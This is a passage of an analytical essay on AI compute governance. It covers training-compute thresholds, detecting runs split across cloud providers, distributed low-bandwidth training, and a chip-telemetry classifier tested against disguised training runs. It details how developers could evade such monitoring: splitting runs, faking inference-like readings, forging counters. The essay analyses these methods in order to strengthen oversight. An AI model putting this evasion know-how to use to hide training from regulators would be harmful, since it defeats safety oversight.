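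Pretraining loss, which the earlier pacing proposal would use, is available during training but only to the developer, and it misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, whereas understating a finished model's capabilities would require selling a worse product or lying about it.

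Operations are harder to disguise from a provider because the customer has to rent the chips. One objection to using them is that the number of operations is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. A model at the level that worried legislators in 2023 would take fewer operations to train today, and a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for this.

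Until recently, many people worried about the opposite problem, that more and more unremarkable models would cross a fixed threshold as developers bought more chips. Ansari reports that training compute for leading systems had been doubling about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The two objections can both be right, because growing budgets push ordinary models above the threshold while better methods let dangerous ones stay below it. Raising the threshold excludes more ordinary models but also misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

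### Frontier models below the threshold

Anthropic gave an example of the second problem when it disclosed that most of this year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. 机器之心 reports a stronger prediction from the same article, that a developer who put no limit on the pace of its own research might still be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26.

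Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer may therefore need a very large number of chips even if no single training run exceeds the threshold. A regulator could then notice the company but have no legal ground to ask about its runs.

How much the figures undermine a 10^26 threshold depends on the word "most". Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post by backslashN, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than that. He reasons that if the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a model of that level would still take about 10^26. Both inputs are guesses, but if they are roughly right, another threefold efficiency gain would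 put such a run well below the threshold.

The figures also show how little outsiders can tell about a run once it is over. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that people often overestimate the computing power needed to train the company's models. Those people could use the finished models and knew a good deal about the company. Without the developer's records or a provider's readings, a regulator who suspected a developer of understating its operations would have had no better basis for a challenge.

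A layered screen misses the most runs when the compute threshold comes first, because a customer cleared from billing records never reaches the classifier. Suppose a ban covers models above a certain level of capability, and half of the runs able to produce one need fewer operations than the screening threshold. Even a perfect classifier applied after that threshold would miss half the prohibited runs, and one that caught 90 per cent of the runs that reached it would find 45 per cent overall.

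If the ban is set at 10^26 operations, those smaller runs are lawful and the screen has not technically missed anything. The public would be no safer, and the fault would lie in the law rather than the detector.

### What a lower threshold would cost

Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations. Its most prominent critic has been David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump. In October 2026, after a draft federal bill with that limit began to circulate, Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the rule would burden smaller developers and favour well-funded laboratories. He put leading models at around 10^27 operations,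 a hundred times the proposed limit.

Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken that last comparison because many models near the frontier used less than a tenth of 10^27 FLOP. The worry about small companies is still reasonable. SB 53 addresses it by placing its heaviest duties only on developers with large revenues. That works for a transparency law, but a ban could not easily exempt companies without revenue, because a developer training in secret may have none.

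If the legal limit falls to 10^25, a run of 5 × 10^25 becomes prohibited, so flagging it is a correct detection, even if the lower limit burdens small developers. False alarms come from lawful work on similar numbers of chips. Many more chatbots, scientific projects and document-processing jobs run on 3,800 H100s than on 38,000, and a provider that assumed full published chip speed as a precaution would have to check customers with as few as 1,300.

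Suppose a provider has 20 customers large enough to reach 10^26 operations and 200 large enough to reach 10^25. Its classifier detects 90 per cent of prohibited runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful customers. If one customer in each group is breaking the rule, the higher threshold produces about one false alarm for every correct one, and the lower threshold produces about eleven. If the lower limit puts five of the 200 customers in breach, the ratio falls to about two to one, but the provider still has to disturb about ten lawful customers instead of about one.

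These customer numbers are invented, and no one has published the real ones. But they illustrate why a provider would want a low-effort check, such as a customer declaration, before acting on an alarm at 10^25.

The lower threshold would also be a temporary fix. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress. After that, runs producing equally capable models would again fall below the threshold, and the next cut would cover customers with only a few hundred H100s.

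## Finding a run split across accounts or providers

A compute threshold applies to a single training run, so a developer can try to avoid it by dividing the run into parts that each look like a smaller job below the threshold. This is called compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes two algorithms that cloud providers could use to find such runs. The paper argues from a list of assumptions that the algorithms would work. It doesn't test either one on real or simulated workloads, so it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

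Seferis and Fist sort evasion into three kinds. In sequential splitting, the parts run one after another, each continuing from the previous part's weights. In parallel splitting, the parts run at the same time and share updates. Disguise keeps the run whole but changes its readings to resemble those of inference or scientific computing. They consider sequential splitting the easiest and cheapest for the evader because the computation hardly changes.

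### What the scheme assumes

The scheme builds on the screening process of Heim and colleagues and rests on five assumptions.

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
- Those providers can record each workload's chips, hours and network traffic without reading code or data.
- They can check who their customers are.
- They report large workloads and their owners to one another or to a central body.
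- Developers will not wait years for a model. Training typically takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume that nobody would accept more than about 18 months.

The second and third assumptions are close to what large providers already do. The first is less helpful than it looks, because it is about the number of providers that could host a whole run. Many more providers could host one part of a split run, and if the smaller ones do not report, nobody can add up all the parts.

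The main gap is the lack of reporting between providers. Seferis and Fist think it would be technically easy, since providers already hold the information and could send an identifier in place of the customer's legal name. But a customer's compute can be added up across providers only if they all use the same identifier for that customer. If providers reported to a central body, they would not have to show their customer lists to competitors. Seferis and Fist expect the main difficulty to be political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest that providers could start exchanging information voluntarily before any such agreement.

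How strict the scheme has to be depends on how long we assume an evader will wait. Seferis and Fist consider a run effectively safe if detection forces the evader to spread it over three years or more, because the state of the art will have advanced by then.

### Sorting one workload

Algorithm 1 labels a single workload. The example below applies it to the customer from the first section, who rents 4,000 H100s and says they will be used to serve a chatbot.

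1. The provider looks up the customer's identity.
2. The provider asks the customer to declare what the workload is.
3. If the customer declares training, the algorithm accepts this and returns "training" without further checks. This customer has declared a chatbot, so the algorithm continues.
4. The provider works out three quantities: the total operations the chips could perform in the time booked, their speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers, meaning how much data they can exchange per second.
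5. The provider compares these with three thresholds, called C for total operations, R for speed and B for bandwidth. If the workload reaches all three, the label is "training".
6. If it reaches only one or two, the label is "potentially training".
7. If it reaches none, the label is "non-training".

A declaration can therefore count against a customer but never in their favour. A customer who declares a chatbot faces the same three thresholds as one who declares a weather simulation. Heim and colleagues outlined a process in which the classifier tests what the customer declared, but Algorithm 1 does not use declarations this way.

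Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold C at 10^24 operations for a legal limit of 10^26, a hundred times lower, because several smaller workloads may add up to one large run. At full published speed, 1,000 H100s perform 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^24 in about 12 days.

R should be low enough that nobody can train a frontier model below it in less than three or four years. Doing 10^26 operations in three years, or about 95 million seconds, takes roughly 1.06 × 10^18 operations a second, the published speed of about 1,100 H100s. B should match the speed of the best connections between AI chips.

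The chatbot's 4,000 H100s exceed R as soon as they start and pass C on the third day. The label then depends on what B measures, which the paper leaves open. If B measures how much data the cables can carry, a chatbot on servers built for training reaches all three thresholds, and the provider labels it "training". If B measures how much data the servers exchange, the chatbot probably stays below it and is labeled "potentially training".

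### Adding workloads together

In Algorithm 2, the provider examines all of one customer's workloads that might be training. For every period between the start of the first workload and the end of the last, it adds up the operations of workloads that follow one another, of workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, D, and of combinations of the two. If any sum reaches C, or if the sum divided by the time reaches R, the customer is due for inspection. In this algorithm, C is the legal limit itself, 10^26 operations.

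Suppose Larkspur, the invented company with no licence for large runs, rents 900 H100s from each of five providers. Each group is slower than R, so no provider has a reason to inspect it alone. At full published speed, each group passes 10^24 operations on the thirteenth day, and by then every provider has labelled its part "potentially training" and reported it. The central body sees that the five parts have the same owner and exchange a lot of data. Their combined speed is 4.5 × 10^18 operations a second, more than four times R, which triggers an inspection of Larkspur. At that speed the run would take more than eight months to reach 10^26 operations, so the speed test gives the regulator time to stop it.

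The example works because the five accounts visibly belong to Larkspur. Algorithm 2 starts from one customer's identity, so it would never include accounts with apparently unrelated owners in the same sum. Detection therefore depends heavily on the identity check, which has to connect the accounts first.

The printed algorithm also needs two corrections. It collects only workloads labelled "potentially training", so it would omit those labelled "training", although the accompanying explanation suggests that the sum should include both. Its input covers running and planned workloads, but a provider also needs records of finished workloads to recognise a sequence.

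The test of total operations adds very little. Since R is 10^26 operations divided by three years, any group of workloads that reaches 10^26 in less than three years must have run faster than R on average. The total matters only over longer periods, which Seferis and Fist already regard as safe. With no time limit on the sum, the test would catch a customer who used 500 H100s steadily for a little over six years. In practice, providers following Algorithm 2 would inspect anyone whose connected workloads run faster than about 1,100 H100s.

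### Who would be inspected

Many lawful customers are that large. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. If customers rented just 5 per cent of them for inference in blocks of 1,100, about 700 customers would be due for inspection. The 5 per cent is a guess, but even 1 per cent would mean about 140 customers.

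Short jobs would raise alarms too. A weather simulation that uses 2,000 H100s for one day exceeds R, though it could perform at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/500 of the legal limit. Requiring the speed to stay above R for several weeks would exclude such jobs and still leave time to stop a run that takes months.

Seferis and Fist argue that if future models may be very dangerous, some unnecessary inspections are better than missing a malicious run. They also assume that false alarms do little harm, because few companies can afford frontier training, which they put at around $100 million per model. But their speed threshold also applies to much smaller customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 1,100 H100s cost about $1.6 million a month, which many companies could afford even if they could never pay for a frontier model.

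Some of these alarms come from assuming that chips run at their full published speed. If they reach 34 per cent of it, a provider that measured actual use could apply the same three-year test and inspect only customers with about 3,100 H100s or more.

The other way to reduce false alarms is to assume that developers are less patient. There is some evidence for this. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest training run that makes economic sense:

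longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

The reasoning is that a developer who trains for too long will lose to a competitor who starts later with better chips, better software and more money. At current rates of progress, the formula gives a limit of about 4.5 months. Under a treaty that slows AI development without stopping it, Rahman finds that the limit rises to 740 days. Such a treaty would therefore give evaders a reason to train for longer, because the frontier would advance more slowly.

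| Longest wait assumed | H100s that reach R, at full published speed |
|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 8,500 |
| 18 months | 2,100 |
| 740 days | 1,600 |
| 3 years | 1,100 |
| 4 years | 800 |

Today a provider could set R at 8,500 H100s and spare most inference customers. Under a ban that slowed progress as much as Rahman assumes, R would have to drop to 1,600 or lower. The three-year figure that Seferis and Fist chose looks excessive for the current market but reasonable under such a ban, when a government would most need it.

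At a legal limit of 10^25 operations, the three-year test gives an R of only about 110 H100s (fourteen eight-chip servers), and no regulator could inspect every customer of that size.

### Does disguise only add work?

The main argument for Algorithm 1 is that disguising a training run cannot bring it below the thresholds. According to Seferis and Fist, an evader can add fake activity but cannot reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the run needs.

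This argument is convincing for the number of operations. Training a given model on a given amount of text takes about the same number of operations whatever the readings show, and fake work only adds to the count. Seferis and Fist recommend that experts regularly revise the thresholds as training methods become more efficient. A developer can also reduce the speed, but only by accepting a longer run, so the question is again how long the developer is willing to wait.

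The bandwidth a run needs, however, isn't fixed, because a developer can choose a training method that requires much less communication. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that their method matched ordinary training on models of up to nine billion weights while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that such methods may have made some kinds of fast connection between chips much less important.

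Algorithm 1 would still label a whole run with low bandwidth "potentially training", because a workload needs to reach only one of the three thresholds and the run would far exceed the threshold for operations. The argument therefore holds for a run that isn't split, but only because the algorithm in effect tests size. A disguised training run would be on the same list as about 700 lawful customers, and neither algorithm can tell it apart from them. Inspectors would have to do that, and a good disguise would be designed to deceive them.

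### Training across distant sites

Low bandwidth is a bigger problem for Algorithm 2, which identifies parallel parts by the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it would fail if the parts of a frontier run could train almost independently.

In ordinary training, all the chips pool their results after every batch. With a method called DiLoCo, each site instead trains its own full copy of the model alone for a number of steps. The sites then send only the overall change in their weights, combine these changes and continue from the result. Epoch AI reports that sites have trained alone for up to 500 steps, cutting the data exchanged by a factor of 500, with only a small loss in performance. Developers can also compress each update before sending it.

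The method wastes some computing because copies that train separately diverge. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites suggests that a developer would need six times as many operations. The waste makes a split run larger and more expensive, which helps a regulator who counts chips.

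Seferis and Fist gave several reasons for thinking their algorithm would still work. Even if traffic were cut a thousandfold, a frontier run would still produce a large, noticeable amount of it, and the exchanges would come at regular intervals. Each part of a frontier run would also be big enough to attract attention. The experiments they knew of were tiny, with four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion weights.

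Developers have since gone well beyond that last point. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes pretraining a model with 107 billion weights over a one-gigabit-per-second network, and calls it the largest model trained on such slow connections at the time. Epoch AI found that the largest runs by projects that pool computers over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations by the end of 2025, about a thousandth of what the largest models took.

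*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports what it calls the largest collaborative training run spread across the globe. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run, up to 20 at a time, and each was expected to have eight or more Nvidia B200s, a newer chip than the H100. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Its benchmark results were broadly similar to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, so a run would need to be about 200 times larger to reach 10^26.

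Large companies are working on the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method of Douillard and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits a second. The main aim was reliability. *Agora* (2026), which describes another system for training over the internet, notes that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and that in ordinary training one failed chip can stop all the others. Sites that work more independently avoid this problem, so methods that need little communication will probably keep improving even if nobody wants to evade a rule.

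Covenant-72B can serve as a rough test of D. Seferis and Fist suggest setting D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. In Covenant-72B, the participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed each one 146-fold, so each participant uploaded about 4,400 times less than in a full exchange after every step. "A few orders of magnitude" is too vague to determine whether a provider looking at uploads would notice the connection, since it would if D were 10,000 times below the full exchange but not if D were 1,000 times below it. The outcome would also depend on how the provider counts traffic, because participants downloaded one another's updates too.

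Each participant sent an update roughly every 21 minutes, shrunk from about 290 gigabytes to about two. That averages about 13 megabits a second, which would hardly stand out in a data centre. The traffic did follow the regular pattern that Seferis and Fist expected, with about 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computing. But this was an open project with no reason to hide its schedule, and Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would work against a developer who had a reason to hide it.

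A very low D would also cause more false alarms. Seferis and Fist treat external traffic as suspicious because they think a training run normally stays within one site, but this is becoming less true of lawful work. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters, with more than 100,000 chips, are outgrowing single data centres because of limits on power and cooling. Smaller customers can also buy clusters that span sites. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that WhiteFibre now sells two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster.

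It is hard to judge how soon this weak point will become serious. Epoch AI found that internet-wide training runs had grown about 20-fold a year in compute since 2020. At that pace, a successor to Covenant-72B would reach 10^25 operations by spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. However, Covenant-72B was no larger than the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025, so growth seems to have slowed. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that networks of small contributors will gather enough chips this decade. This should not reassure regulators much, because a rich developer with a reason to hide a run would not depend on small contributors.

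Rahman simulated that kind of developer and concluded that it could exceed every existing compute threshold using clusters too small to require registration. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much over ordinary internet connections as on a single site. The simulation extrapolates a long way from experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion weights, and Rahman warns that the figures above 10^26 operations are especially uncertain. In these scenarios the developer owns the hardware, so cloud providers would have no records of it for Algorithm 2 to add up.

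For this reason, Rahman trusts a chip registry, whistleblower rewards, inspections and ordinary intelligence work more than network readings. A registry suits the problem particularly well because splitting a run makes it less efficient, so the developer has to obtain more chips than a run on one site would need.

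## A classifier that reads the chips' own counters

Sorting customers by size, as Seferis and Fist propose, could leave a regulator with hundreds of customers who might be training AI models. A classifier would shorten that list if it could distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari built such a classifier in June 2026, then repeatedly tried to make it misclassify jobs. It has to detect whether a chip is training at all, whereas the MIT experiments only identified which network a job was training.

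### From nine readings to a probability

Nvidia's data-centre chips keep counters that ordinary management software can read at any time. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them once a second: how busy the cores and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the cores and the memory, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to the rest of the server. Reading these counters does not measurably slow the work, and it reveals no code, training data or weights.

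A single snapshot of the counters is not enough to identify training, so the classifier has to use changes in the readings over time. Rahman and Tajdari examined the arithmetic intensity of 286 configurations of non-training workloads on an H100. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. In 101 of the configurations, it fell within the range typical of training.

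The software cuts each recording into windows, which last 30 seconds in the main test, and condenses the 270 readings in each window into 166 features. Most features are simple statistics, 13 for each of the nine signals, such as the average, the spread and the highest value. Some compare a signal with itself a few seconds earlier to reveal repeating patterns. Others measure signs of a particular kind of work, such as memory use that keeps growing or the idle gaps of a service waiting for requests.

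The features go into a random forest of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree might test whether power varied by more than a certain amount and then, depending on the answer, whether memory use was rising. The software learns each tree's questions from a different random sample of labelled windows, and it chooses each question from a random handful of features, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest's estimate of the probability that a window shows training is roughly the share of trees that classify it as training. If 320 of the 400 do, the probability is about 0.8.

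Combinations of features matter a great deal here. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the evidence from each feature separately, was 89.8 per cent accurate on the same task, about eight points below the forest.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari recommend two forests in sequence. The first identifies AI work, and the second identifies which of that work is training. The second does not use absolute levels, such as average power, because they vary from chip to chip and an evader could imitate them.

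### Results on small machines

The data come from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, although the paper's breakdown by category adds up to only 149. The runs used nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200, with up to eight chips working together. Training made up 867 of the runs, including 421 in which it was disguised. The largest trained models had 70 billion weights. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 were work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

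The forest labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. About 62 per cent of the runs were training, far more than a provider would find among real customers, so the results do not show what share of real alarms would be correct.

Rahman and Tajdari kept all windows from the same run together when they split the data into training and test sets, which avoids the weakness in Weiss and colleagues' split. Different runs of one workload could still end up in both sets. In a harder test, they left out one ordinary workload at a time, trained an early version of the classifier on the other undisguised workloads and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy still averaged 97.6 per cent.

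The classifier also worked on unfamiliar chips. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the training data, accuracy on that model was at least 99.4 per cent. This required training data from a variety of other chips, since classifiers trained on a single consumer chip model often had error rates above 50 per cent on data-centre chips.

Five-second windows were almost as accurate as 30-second ones, at 98.15 per cent. Such short windows are useful under a ban, whereas the best MIT result needed a recording of the whole job.

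These rates are per 30-second window, but a provider has to make decisions about customers. One chip produces 2,880 separate windows a day. At the average false-alarm rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of them on a chip in lawful use, and about 350,000 a day for the customer who runs a chatbot on 4,000 H100s. The provider would need a rule for combining windows, which Rahman and Tajdari do not propose. It could, for example, question a customer if more than a quarter of a day's windows look like training.

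Such a rule would cause very few false alarms if the errors were spread evenly across lawful customers, because nearly all of them would stay close to 3 per cent. But if most errors came from a few lawful workloads that always resemble training, the provider would flag the customers running them however long it watched.

### Five rounds of attack and defence

In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so in five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on recordings of the disguised training, sometimes with extra features. They ended up with 20 families of disguise.

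The retrained classifier detected every family of disguises it had been trained on, but a real evader may invent a new one. Rahman and Tajdari therefore held out each family in turn, training the classifier on ordinary work and the other families, then testing it on the one left out.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining, with the family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
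| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises across several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with access to the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier detected an average of 95.2 per cent across the held-out families without the fifth round, and 92.2 per cent with it. These averages weight every family equally, but an evader would try to choose the most effective, and the classifier caught the best of the first-round disguises only 59 per cent of the time. However, an evader without access to the classifier would have to guess which disguise worked, and a wrong guess could expose the run.

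Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. It may be more likely than that suggests, because they are releasing their own classifier and inviting others to defeat it. Releasing it is a good way to find weaknesses, but a provider that used the public version would give every customer the access that the fifth-round attacker had. Training a private version and replacing it regularly would be safer. Rahman and Tajdari ran only one round in which the evader had access to the classifier, and they leave open whether such an evader can always avoid detection.

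The classifier did worst on a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a few weights, mixed with a lot of other work, and caught 43 per cent of it. A ban on very large runs is not mainly aimed at such jobs. The disguises that involve training across several chips are closer to its target, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of them. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between chips that train together. None of the nine readings measures the fast links between chips directly, so the classifier presumably detects the rhythm that this traffic leaves in the readings.

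Even a detection rate of 43 per cent might be enough to catch a long run. If that rate is per window, as in the main results, the classifier would flag the run far more often than the 3 per cent average for lawful workloads. The run would be harder to distinguish from a lawful workload that the classifier regularly mistakes for training.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the remaining disguises would cost too much at frontier scale. Training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference, and an evader can spread that energy out but cannot avoid using it. A developer that trained only a tenth of the time would need 380,000 H100s instead of 38,000 to finish a run of 10^26 operations in ninety days. The argument is persuasive for a company that rents chips only to train, but weaker for one with a large inference business, because the inference that hides its training may be work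 it has to do anyway.

The paper does not measure how much the successful disguises slowed training. It also covers only disguises written in PyTorch, a standard AI software framework, not ones that reprogram the chip's operations at a lower level.

### Choosing the cut-off

Because the forest produces a probability, its operator can change the decision cut-off without retraining it. A regulator checking a site where all training is forbidden might set the cut-off at 0.3 and take a closer look at a window that scores 0.4. A cloud provider that had set it at 0.8 to avoid flagging lawful customers would not investigate the same window.

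A provider could also use two cut-offs. A moderate score might lead it to ask for an updated declaration, which is little trouble for an honest customer, while only a high score sustained for days would justify restricting the customer's chips. Rahman and Tajdari report detection and false-alarm rates for only one setting, so we can't work out how many extra false alarms the regulator would accept or how many runs the provider would miss. Each would first have to measure this on its own workloads.

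More detailed counters might help with the scores in between. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nvidia's profiling software, which engineers normally run to find out why a program is slow. Rahman and Tajdari describe Wave as a method for identifying types of inference, but the code published with it (sept-usc's *Wave*) tests more specifically whether a model is at least or at most as large as someone claims.

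Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. Providers could not profile workloads continuously at that speed, but they might profile a short sample of a doubtful one. A reliable upper limit on model size could help rule out a large training run. A model with no more than a billion weights, for example, would have to process about 17 quadrillion tokens to use 10^26 training operations, which is implausible. However, the published code measures inference, so someone would first have to show that the method also works on training.

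### Who can alter the readings

A cloud provider can collect the counters from a customer's chips itself, but a regulator has to rely on readings that pass through the operator's software. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explain that anyone with full control of a server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's chips. Even the H100 has no sealed log. An operator who can send the classifier readings from a different job can evade detection, even if the classifier is 98 per cent accurate.

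Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would be needed:

- a way of reading the counters that the operator cannot tamper with;
- a signature on the readings, made with a key built into the hardware, along with measures to stop the operator from sending old readings again;
- a check at start-up that the monitoring program and its classifier are the approved versions.

All three have to work, because an operator who can replace the classifier does not need to forge the readings. In November, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) wrote in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant reading paths and verified monitoring software do not yet exist. Others have suggested measuring from outside the chip instead, but Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing an operator could hide. Power readings can still supplement the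 counters. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, some disguises made the rest of the computer draw extra power, which a meter at the wall socket recorded but the chip's counters missed.

Ansari considers existing counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile operator, because engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari also cites an estimate that secure metering on the chip would take leading manufacturers between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, it would be widespread sometime between 2032 and 2034. Signing the existing counters' readings might take less time than building a new meter, but it would still require changes to chips or their built-in software.

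Trusted execution environments, the protected areas that confidential computing relies on, are one possible shortcut because they should keep approved software safe even if someone has taken over the rest of the machine. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks they could be a robust way to monitor AI systems but is unsure whether their security assumptions are acceptable. Monfared and colleagues are more sceptical. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's versions, and others have broken Nvidia's confidential computing at low cost. Nvidia does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks, which an operator with the chips in its own building is best placed to attempt.

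Monfared and colleagues therefore tried a method that doesn't use the counters. Their verifier sends a chip a puzzle and times the answer, which arrives late if the chip is busy with other work. They tested this on an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre chip, while it also ran a language model, and a larger model delayed the answer more. Another test checks whether a block of random data is still in the chip's fast memory, because the answer takes longer if the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room.

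Readings are harder to fake with this method, but it measures how busy a chip is, not what the chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari cite the work as a way to detect training, yet the timing tests used language models only for inference. Running the puzzles continuously also uses power and computing time. Monfared and colleagues present the results as rough indicators, not proof. For now, a regulator facing a hostile operator can choose between detailed readings that the operator can forge and cruder ones that do not separate training from inference.

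Another option is to make large-scale training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes experiments on chips that have fast connections only within small groups. In theory, the slow connections between groups would block training but still allow inference. MIRI, where Rahman works, treats recognising training and limiting connections as two approaches to the same problem. Training methods that need little communication would weaken these limits, just as they make split runs harder to detect.

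### From eight chips to thousands

The runs in this experiment used at most eight chips and lasted less than three minutes on average, whereas a prohibited run might use 38,000 chips for ninety days. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication between chips, and their results with several chips suggest the same. But most chips in a large cluster are in different servers, joined by kinds of connection that the experiment did not include.

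The gaps in the lawful workloads tested are a bigger concern. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, such as commercial chatbots. The 3.06 per cent false-alarm rate therefore excludes the workload that a provider would most need to recognise. The tests also left out large data-processing jobs.

Providers could fill this gap more easily than researchers, because they already run such services and could record them as Heim and colleagues suggested. They would also need separate data for other hardware, because the experiment covered only Nvidia chips and a substantial amount of computing runs on chips designed by Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

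### Reinforcement learning looks like both

The classifier treats a chip as either training or doing something else. Reinforcement learning does not fit that division, because it includes generating rollouts, which is inference. Recent measurements show that this step often takes up most of the run.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that rollouts took 49 per cent of the time for each training step on one set of tasks and 58 per cent on a version with longer reasoning. Earlier studies they cite found shares from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts use up to 70 per cent of computing resources when answers can be 16,000 tokens long. Longer answers raise the share, so it will probably grow as models take on longer tasks.

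Rollouts take up a smaller share of the operations than of the time. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) counts two operations per weight per token for generating an attempt, two for scoring it with another model and six for the update, which makes inference 40 per cent of the total. SortedRL explains that the chips spend much of the rollout time waiting for data from memory, so a regulator who estimated operations from chip-hours would overestimate the size of a run dominated by rollouts.

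*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to build reasoning models for Cantonese, shows how a training run might look mostly like inference to a provider. In the longer of its two reinforcement learning stages, a typical step for the smaller model lasted 462 seconds, of which 373 were spent on generation. The chips would produce about twelve 30-second windows of inference followed by three of other work, mostly training. A classifier could label every window correctly and still find that only about 19 per cent looked like training, or about 13 per cent for the larger model. A provider that questioned customers only when the share exceeded a quarter would not question this one.

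This stage took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all the project's other training apart from its first reinforcement stage. The project did not pre-train a model from scratch, so the ratio would be different for a frontier developer.

*ReFlow* (2026) reports that newer systems increasingly generate rollouts on one set of chips and update the weights on another. The classifier should still recognise the chips doing the updates, but it would make the run look smaller than it is. Suppose Larkspur uses 32,000 of its 40,000 H100s for rollouts and 8,000 for updates. At 34 per cent of their published speed, the 8,000 chips would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in ninety days. With the proportions from Learning-Zone Energy, the whole run would take about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The provider would also need to establish that the other 32,000 chips belonged to the same run and were not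 serving customers.

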